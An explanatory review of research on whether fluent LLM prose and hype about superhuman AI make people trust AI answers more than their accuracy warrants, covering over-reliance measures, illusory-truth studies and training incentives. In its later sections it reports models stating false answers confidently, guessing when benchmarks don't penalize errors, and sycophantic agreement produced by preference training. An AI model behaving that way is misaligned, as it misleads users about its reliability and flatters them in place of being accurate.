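# Why fluent AI text and claims of superhuman intelligence may lead people to trust AI too much

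## What does the claim say, and how much trust is too much?

Large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. They write fluent, well-organised prose whether or not it is true. The companies that sell these systems and the press also tell people that AI is more intelligent than humans or soon will be. Some psychologists and AI researchers think that this fluency and these claims lead people to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. A stronger version of the claim is that people will follow AI even over a human expert or a conventional algorithm, such as a credit-scoring system, that gives only a number or a label.

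*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, restates the now common idea that readers can mistake fluent language for factual accuracy or expertise. It also cautions that seeing AI as human-like does not lead to trust in any simple way.

### Kidd and Birhane's argument

The clearest early statement of the claim came in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, in a two-page *Science* article by Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane, of the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin.

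Kidd and Birhane start their argument with how people learn from one another. From early childhood, people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when information comes from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. They cite an experiment in which children learned better from a speaker who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. Relying on confidence works well when it is a clue to knowledge. Among people it often is, because speakers show their doubts when they say "I think", pause, correct themselves or stumble over words. Kidd and Birhane wrote that generative AI gave no such signals and delivered every answer in the same assured prose, so readers had no cue for telling which answers were unreliable.

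If people learn more readily from a source that seems knowledgeable, then exaggerated claims that make an AI system seem more knowledgeable will also make people more likely to believe all its answers, including the false ones. Kidd and Birhane blamed inflated portrayals of AI for the "popular misconception that these models exceed human-level reasoning". They added that companies have financial and legal reasons to present their models as intelligent or even sentient, and that the public is easily persuaded. In a 1944 experiment, viewers read intentions even into the movements of simple geometric shapes.

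The rest of Kidd and Birhane's argument is about timing. People ask a chatbot a question when they are unsure of the answer, which is also when they are easiest to persuade. Once they have an answer, they become less uncertain and less curious, and they give later evidence less weight than they would have before. A false answer can have this effect as strongly as a true one. Repetition then strengthens the belief, even if it contradicts something the person already knew, and people pass the belief on to each other. Kidd and Birhane concluded that fixing a faulty model does not fix the beliefs it has already spread. They expected generative AI to influence beliefs more than search engines and other recommendation systems do.

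The article based its argument on earlier psychology and reported no experiment of its own. The studies behind its main steps were about children listening to people, or adults reading repeated statements. Applying them to an adult reading a chatbot's reply is a plausible extrapolation, but it could fail, because someone who notices that a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything might learn to ignore its tone. Kidd and Birhane seem to have recognized this gap, since they asked auditors to measure how much users think AI systems know and how much they trust the output.

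Some of their premises about AI are also out of date. They wrote that generative models have no representation of uncertainty and no ability to communicate it. The first claim was doubtful even then, because research from 2022 had found signals inside LLMs that help predict whether an answer is right. The second is no longer true, because LLMs now hedge and decline some questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

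A weaker premise still holds, that LLMs convey their uncertainty poorly to readers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares several ways of measuring LLMs' confidence, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. A measure is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by confidence inferred from repeated sampling of answers, then hedges such as "probably", and last the percentages that models stated outright. The belief that AI reasons at a human level was easier to call a misconception in 2023 than it is in 2026, when AI outperforms people at a growing number of tasks.

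### How an LLM can be fluent and wrong

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) explains how these systems work. Developers first adjust a model on a very large body of text until, given any passage, it produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Further training on sample answers and human raters' preferences shifts the probabilities towards replies that people judge helpful, harmless or honest. The company then builds the model into a product, which may add web search and other tools. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model almost always gets them right, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum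 and colleagues (2025) work out that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. Those false answers will be as well formed as the correct ones.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Kalai, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different scholarly-sounding title and a different year, all of them wrong. None of these systems was searching the web. A user could have caught any of these mistakes in a minute by checking, but nothing in the wording suggested the answers were wrong.

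Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its Opus 5 model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. An article on two of the company's other models, *Behold Mythos!*, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested for factual recall but fifteenth for how often a model admits ignorance or declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. So a model can recall more facts than its rivals and still be worse at signalling when it is likely to be wrong. This also matters for claims of superhuman intelligence, because a company would naturally advertise the ranking for recall. Lin counts both "just autocomplete" and "superhuman reasoner" among the slogans that mislead people about LLMs, because each inflates a real feature of the systems into a general account of them.

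### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether people trust AI too much depends on what trust means. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is what the person does with the advice. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, and here it depends mainly on how often the answers are right. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing people's decisions.

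How much people say they trust AI may not match how much they rely on it. An accountant who tells a survey that chatbots are unreliable may still paste a chatbot's figure into a report because checking it would take an hour. Someone else may express great trust in AI and still check every claim out of professional habit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that trust guides the intention to rely, but saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk also affect what people do. It adds that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reaches a similar view of trust questionnaires. People can give a system a high trust rating simply because it agrees with them, and such a rating is no evidence that they could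 spot its mistakes.

"Trust in AI" can also mean different things. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) separate competence trust, the belief that a system can do what it should, from alignment trust, the belief that the system or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. Fluent prose and claims of superhuman intelligence bear mostly on competence trust. A person might think an AI system is brilliant and its maker greedy, and a survey question about "trust in AI" would mix the two judgments. Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust in their sense requires the trusted party to have motives and commitments. This dispute matters little for the psychological question, and Gabriel and colleagues keep the everyday word, partly because many users experience the relationship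 as one of trust.

They also stress that trust can be too low. People who reject good advice miss its benefits, and some users distrust AI systems that outperform humans. The goal is therefore for users to be calibrated too, with their trust matching the AI's accuracy. Someone who feels 80% sure of a chatbot's answers should find that about 80% of them are correct.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

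Most experiments on reliance use the same procedure. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. Where the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the AI advises 200, and the participant settles on 170. The weight on advice is (170 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.7, meaning the participant moved 70% of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean they adopted it. When the answers are categories, such as true or false, researchers instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

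A weight of 0.7 can make an estimate more or less accurate. If the true number is 190, it cuts the participant's error from 90 to 20, but if the true number is 110, it raises the error from 10 to 60. Rates of agreement and switching also measure only influence, so we can't tell whether trust is excessive without knowing the correct answers.

Measuring reliance also requires knowing the participant's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can infer reliance from the final answer, because the person may have ignored the advice. If one is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes. A person who was right can reject the bad advice or follow it, and a person who was wrong can follow the good advice or reject it. Under this scheme, only following bad advice counts as over-reliance.

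These measures work better for single answers than for conversations. A chatbot's reply may contain six claims, four of them right, and a user may accept the general approach but drop the details. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures don't work in such cases, and suggest tracking how much of a system's text users keep in their final drafts, or how their decisions change during an exchange. The experiments also cover a narrow range of people and systems. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

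### When following becomes excessive

People who often follow an AI's advice do not necessarily trust it too much. Suppose an AI would answer 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone would answer 60 correctly. If the person knew only these two figures, they should follow the AI every time.

A person who always follows the AI will still get some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Then both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8. Only the AI is right on 32, and only the person is right on 12. The person's final score depends on whose answer they choose on those 44 questions where they disagree.

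| What the person does when the two disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 60 |
| Follows it in a random 32 of the 44 cases | about 75 |
| Always follows it | 80 |
| Follows it exactly when it is right | 92 |

The avoidable loss from always following the AI is the 12 questions that the person would have got right alone. The other 8 were lost anyway because both got them wrong. The random strategy follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal one does, yet scores worse than always following. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and splits the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following on the wrong occasions. The random strategy's whole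 shortfall from 92 is discrimination loss.

Their framework compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information, so whether reliance is excessive also depends on what the person could have known. If nothing in the question or the reply helps to tell good advice from bad, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in all 44 disagreements, since it is right in 32 of them, and the 12 losses would be bad luck. If there were warning signs, such as an impossible date or a subject the person knew well, the rational decision-maker's score would rise towards 92, and a person who always followed the AI would be relying on it too much.

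How often the same person's behaviour counts as over-reliance depends on the definition. The oldest and broadest definition, used in 10 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, includes every case in which a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. Under that definition, the person who always follows the AI over-relies 20 times. If researchers count only the cases where the person was right at first, the number is 12. Under the definition that Guo and colleagues propose, with no warning signs available, it is zero.

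Counting the wrong answers a person followed can make them seem to rely on the AI too much when they should have relied on it more. Suppose the person follows the AI in every disagreement except two, and the AI was right in both. The final score is 78, better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, so this person should have followed the AI more. Yet 20 of the 22 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like serious over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the published research and take it as a reason to give up the usual definition.

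Kidd and Birhane would object to the example's comparison with an unaided person. They held that human error rates are the wrong baseline for judging AI, because people signal their doubts and AI does not. The arithmetic partly supports them. Hesitation and hedging help a listener decide which advice to reject, so they can raise the score above 80. An adviser who is right 75% of the time and sounds unsure on exactly the questions it gets wrong could be more useful than one who is right 80% of the time and always sounds certain. But this argument is about how useful the adviser is, and a person who has only the second adviser, and no other clue, still does better to follow it than to answer alone.

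### The links the hypothesis needs

The hypothesis is a chain of separate claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

For the claim to hold, smooth wording itself must make people find a statement more credible. To show this, an experimenter has to vary the style while keeping the facts the same. Otherwise, readers might find well-written text more credible because they know it is often accurate.

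The hypothesis also requires that people who hear that AI surpasses humans rate its answers as more credible than people who don't. Gabriel and colleagues think marketing and the technology press contribute to undue trust in AI's abilities. But they also cite a 2020 review, from before the current chatbots, which found that trust in virtual and embedded AI systems tends to start high and fall with use, possibly because the systems don't live up to expectations. If that pattern holds for LLMs, hype might matter most for new users and could even backfire. Since the hypothesis combines hype with fluency, it also matters whether the two effects add up or whether hype adds little for readers already persuaded by good prose.

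For the claim to hold, people must then act on what they believe. A reader may rate an answer as persuasive and still ask a doctor. Trust ratings are only weakly connected to reliance, so a questionnaire cannot show whether people will act on an answer. Researchers need to observe what people do when they can compare the AI's answer with their own or with a rival adviser's.

Lastly, the person's action has to go beyond what the AI's accuracy warrants. This link is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing how accurate the AI is on the question, how well the person would have done without it, and what clues to its errors the person had. Few studies outside the laboratory have all three facts. Ibrahim and colleagues, who regard overreliance on LLMs as a serious risk, concede that the known cases of harm are often isolated, and they attribute the shortage of evidence partly to a lack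 of valid measures. They also doubt that better AI will solve the problem. As systems improve, errors become rarer, but those that remain look more convincing, so a person may be less likely to catch each one.

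## Why does well-written text seem more likely to be true?

Psychology and economics offer different explanations. The psychological explanation is that text that is easy to read feels right, and people mistake that feeling for evidence. The economic explanation is that until recently, writing well took education and time, so good writing was a real sign that the writer knew the subject, and readers learned to rely on it. Both explanations predict that people will trust fluent AI text more than they should. But they rest on different evidence, and the economic one leaves more room for readers to learn not to rely on fluency.

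### Repetition and ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a reader finds it to take in information. Good grammar and clear structure increase it. A legible typeface and having read the same sentence before also increase it, though neither affects whether the sentence is true.

Most of the evidence that this ease affects belief comes from experiments on repetition. In an early experiment, published in 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people judged more statements, some repeated and some new. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later article on the same effect in opinions, recounts that they rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory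 truth effect.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. There were fewer small studies with null results than expected. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This effect is small. A randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. In *The truth about the truth*, an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) found broadly similar effects of 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance, and 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones.

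Repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as in true ones, and some studies found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts. The effect was weaker for news headlines, at 0.17. It nearly vanished, at 0.10, when participants had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, compared with 0.47 when they only read it. Readers who are already checking whether a statement is true seem much harder to sway through repetition.

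These results bear on AI prose only if repetition works by making statements easier to process. That is the leading theory, but Ye and colleagues describe an alternative, the referential theory. In this theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, forming a more coherent network. If this were the only process involved, good writing would do little to make a statement about something unfamiliar more believable, because the reader would have no earlier encounter with it to build on. The two theories are compatible, and both processes may be at work.

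A cleaner test makes a statement easier to read without repeating it. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition.

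Even that small effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought, according to *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), which combined data from two new online experiments with the published studies. In the new experiments, participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them.

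This research is also hard to apply to chatbots because nearly all the repetition experiments mixed repeated and new statements, so each participant could feel the difference. Ye and colleagues found only five effect sizes from experiments in which each person saw just one kind. Those averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether repetition had an effect. Using a chatbot is more like seeing just one kind of statement, since every reply is about equally smooth. If ease of reading affects belief only when people can contrast easier and harder text, it can't make one reply more believable than the next, though it could still favour the chatbot over a clumsily written web page.

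### Good writing as a sign of knowledge

In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), the psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposed that people learn to associate ease with truth because, in ordinary life, statements that are easy to process tend to be true. To test this, he gave participants a training phase in which easy statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they judged easy statements less likely to be true than difficult ones, reversing the usual effect. Participants who had learned to distrust text in readable colours also distrusted another kind of easy statement, those they had seen before.

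According to a theory in economics, a signal is reliable if it is much harder for people to produce when they lack the quality it indicates. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prose. Articulate text used to take substantial education and editing to produce, so polish was a sign of competence, though an imperfect one. People can now produce such text with an LLM with almost no effort, whether or not the content is sound.

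Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 texts each make one claim. Fifty come from writers who know the subject and get it right, and 50 from writers who don't and get it wrong. If the knowledgeable writers produce polished text 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, 40 of the polished texts are true and 20 are false. A reader who first gave a text a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that to 67% (40 out of 60) if the text is polished. If it is clumsy, the reader should lower the chance to 25%, because only 10 of the 40 clumsy texts are true.

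Now let a machine write the texts. It is also right half the time, but it polishes everything.

| Who writes the 100 texts (invented numbers) | Polished and true | Polished and false | Chance that a polished text is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Half people, half machine | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| Machine only | 50 | 50 | 50% |

When a machine's right and wrong answers are equally polished, readers should ignore the polish and go by how often the machine is right. If it is right 50% of the time, someone who still applies the old rule will be 67% confident in its claims, which is 17 points too high. If it is right 90% of the time, the same rule gives about 95%, which is only 5 points too high. Trusting polish therefore does the most damage when a machine is often wrong, or when a generally good one is answering on a subject where it is weak.

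There is field evidence that writing used to work as a signal and then stopped. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before LLMs, employers favoured proposals tailored to the job, with good reason, because these took effort and predicted who would finish the work. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. After LLMs came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish, and employers became much less willing to pay for it.

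Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found that after Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead.

These employers responded as the arithmetic implies they should, which counts against the idea that readers are unable to drop an outdated rule. But unlike most chatbot users, they saw many applications side by side, had money at stake and found out whether the work got done. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine sees one answer and may never learn that it was wrong. Tailoring is also related to smooth prose but not the same, because it measures how closely a proposal addresses the job.

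Readers also judge writers by their writing outside the job market. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs of political opinion alone and with AI help. They then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. With AI help, the odds that a reader would put the same writer at a higher level of education were about five times as high, and the odds that the writer would seem to be a native English speaker were about four times as high.

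### Experiments on AI text

Zhang and colleagues use the term "fluency trap" for readers' tendency to keep trusting polished text as if it still took effort to produce. To test it, they recruited 81 people online, excluding anyone who claimed expertise in the topics, and gave each three short academic summaries on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, while others were fabricated in the same scholarly style, including one about a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person saw one of the three summaries without a label or other signal. Among these unlabelled summaries, false ones received an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78.

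This is weak evidence for the fluency trap, though Zhang and colleagues took it as confirmation. The difference had a p-value of 0.43, so if readers on average rated true and false texts alike, a gap at least this big would still appear in 43% of such experiments. The result doesn't show that readers saw no difference either, because the range of true gaps that fit the data, calculated from the reported figures, runs from roughly 0.7 points in favour of the accurate texts to 1.7 in favour of the fabricated ones. Each participant also rated only one unlabelled text. The true one was always about quantum computing and the false ones about silk or matcha, so the experiment can't separate the effect of truth from that of topic.

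A larger problem is that every summary was polished. With no clumsy version for comparison, the experiment can't show that polish raised ratings. Readers who ignored style and knew nothing about the history of silk would also have failed to tell the texts apart. People often do better when they have information other than style to judge by. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. The best support for the fluency trap in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes from the participants' comments. One said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged them by how they "flowed".

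*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026), a paper presented at the information-systems conference AMCIS, describes an experiment that would supply the missing comparison. Professionals receive AI advice containing a planted logical error. The researchers vary how eloquent the advice is, keep the analysis the same, and test whether eloquence makes the professionals less likely to catch the error. The abstract gives the design and expected contributions but no findings.

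Very few completed experiments come close to this design. Outside AI, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. For AI text, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rewrite each one under four instructions, ranging from "Refine this post" to a request that also asked for a new idea. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts, all unlabelled. Before the study, the researchers predicted that AI rewriting would make the posts seem more trustworthy by making them clearer.

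Rewriting LinkedIn posts had no detectable effect on how honest and knowledgeable the author seemed or how trustworthy the post was. On a five-point scale, the rewritten posts scored 0.016 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.093 to 0.125. This null result is more informative than the one from the fluency-trap study, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out anything but a small average effect. But it may not apply to other kinds of text, and nobody judged whether a particular claim was true. LinkedIn users tend to write competently already, so there was less to improve than in a confused email.

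An average near zero can also occur when opposite reactions cancel out. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the rewritten ones lower than the originals, while those who said they had not tended to rate them slightly higher. Polish might have helped with some readers and made others suspicious. But this pattern relies on what participants reported afterwards, and they could barely identify the AI-altered posts. They judged 49% of all the posts correctly, with "don't know" counted as a miss.

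The evidence from everyday use is only suggestive. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses "fluency" to mean a person's skill at working with AI. The company used an automated system to look for signs of that skill in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users in those conversations were 5.2 percentage points less likely than users in the others to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. They were also 14.7 points more likely to spell out their goal, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference.

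One explanation is that people treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. Anthropic offers others that are just as plausible. Facts may matter less in designing a web page than in writing a legal analysis, and people can check an app by running it without leaving a trace in the chat. The study was observational, so nobody assigned users to receive polished or rough work. It compared conversations with and without artifacts, which differ in many ways besides polish.

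### Style, organisation and information

Well-written text usually has other strengths besides smooth sentences. It may be better organised, leave out irrelevant details and contain more facts. Each of these features is evidence that a text is right only to the extent that it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Good grammar is not such evidence for LLMs, because their false statements are as grammatical as their true ones. Good organisation and specific facts could be, and they also make a text easier to check. A reader can more easily spot a missing step in a well-ordered argument, and can look up a date or a name but not a vague assurance.

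Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that readers notice the added information more than the smoother style. On 100-point scales, AI help made paragraphs seem 9.5 points clearer but 23.4 points more informative. The effect was also larger when the AI supplied more of the content. When it saw only a number for how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, it had to invent the reasons, and readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales. When it rewrote the writer's own full paragraph, the shift was 4.8 points, and some of that may still reflect changed content, since rewriting can alter what a text says. In a follow-up with another 8,798 readers, people trusted the AI-assisted writers more, and found their text more persuasive, when the AI had changed the impression more.

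*Lost Before Translation* (2026) asked people to rate scientific texts before and after they had been repeatedly passed from one AI to another for rewriting. On a seven-point scale, trust in a cautiously worded text rose from 3.56 to 4.30, and trust in a boldly worded one rose from 3.19 to 4.36. These effects are much bigger than those in the LinkedIn experiment, but they are similarly difficult to interpret because the rewriting also turned hedges into firmer statements, making the final versions more certain as well as smoother. What people said they would do seemed to change less than their trust did.

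Information can also mislead. In the LinkedIn experiment, telling the AI to add a new idea raised trustworthiness by 0.23 points compared with telling it only to refine the text. Readers had no way of knowing that the AI had made up the idea and that the author had never approved it. A human writer who gives an exact date has usually looked it up or remembered it, but an LLM can make one up as easily as it writes a well-formed sentence, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Specific details from an LLM are therefore most useful to readers who will check them.

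Akpinar and colleagues note that, in studies of AI-assisted writing, language models improve grammar and fluency but may reduce depth or originality. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers asked authors to edit abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and some by AI. Participants found the AI abstracts more readable, at 73 against 68. When they didn't know the source, they also thought the AI abstracts were closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. This preference may be reasonable, because readability is part of what makes an abstract good. But contrary to the general pattern, participants with doctorates made substantially more edits to the AI abstracts, perhaps because experience had taught them what to look for besides fluent prose.

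## Why do AI answers sound so sure, and does that convince people?

Fluent prose can express doubt, as when a doctor writes, "This looks like a sprain, but I'd want an X-ray to be sure." LLMs can write this way too, but they still give many wrong answers without expressing any doubt, largely because of how developers train and test them.

### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, whether or not the text is true. People who write down someone's date of birth usually state it without hedging, and people who don't know it usually leave it out. So after "She was born on", text is far more likely to continue with a date than with an admission that the writer doesn't know.

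Better training text would not solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that models would still produce false answers after this stage even if the text contained no errors and included many admissions of ignorance. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting true statements from false ones, using a mix that is half true statements from the training text and half random errors. Any LLM can do this sorting by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A well-calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. Models get unfamiliar birthdays wrong far more often than spelling because wrong birthdays are harder to tell from right ones than misspellings are.

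Good calibration at this stage doesn't lead to cautious wording. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is as uncertain as it should be, but it prints a single date each time it answers. People can see the uncertainty only if they ask several times and compare the replies, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai.

Later training can make even the internal probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already described this trade-off, in which later training reduces false statements but makes calibration somewhat worse.

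One of those later stages is preference training. Human raters see two replies to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a scoring model to the choices, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the chance of preferring the higher-scoring reply to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The developers then train the LLM to write replies that score highly. Accuracy raises the score only if raters notice it and prefer it, and anything else they like raises the score too.

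Suppose two versions of a reply contain the same facts, one in an assured tone and one with hedges, and raters choose the assured version 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the assured version must score about 0.41 points higher. Training can turn this small difference into a strong tendency. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the LLM close to its starting point. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the standard formula, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1. If training fully succeeded, an LLM that used to write both versions equally often would write the assured one about 98% of the time.

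The same process can produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. If raters slightly prefer replies that support their own opinions, replies that agree with the user will score higher whether or not the user is right. A confident reply that confirms what the user already thought may be especially persuasive, although neither its tone nor its agreement is evidence that it is correct.

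It is less certain how much of the assured tone comes from preference training. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) propose it as one hypothesis in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, citing research in which people preferred detailed and generally longer explanations. Their other hypothesis is that once an LLM has given an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it, so an explanation written afterwards will tend to sound like a defence. They compare this to people overrating an option after choosing it. If preference training were the main cause, models without it should sound less sure, whereas the second hypothesis predicts the same tone in any model that answers first and explains afterwards, even one trained without human raters.

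Developers and users can get an LLM to express doubt with a simple instruction such as "mention that you are not sure". Getting it to write like someone who really is unsure seems to be harder. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 imitate students talking through problems, and the imitations were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. The model also overestimated the students' chances of getting each step right, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 when the researchers supplied more context.

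### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, any answer that might be right has an expected score above zero, even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance.

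Most AI benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

Kalai and colleagues compared the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to those results and show how much the scoring rule matters.

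| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

A ranking by accuracy would put the older model, o4-mini, first, but only because such a ranking doesn't penalize errors. When o4-mini answered, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. A user who can't check the answers would therefore be much better off with the newer model.

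Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores. The link is more direct when developers train an LLM on questions with checkable answers and reward only correct answers, since the same arithmetic then applies during training.

This arithmetic explains why LLMs answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they sound sure. On a test that counts right answers, "probably 1912, but this is a guess" could still get full marks. The lack of hedging must have another cause, such as raters' preferences or the matter-of-fact style of the training text.

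More recent models still guess too much, even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. Stating the scoring rule in the question helped. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

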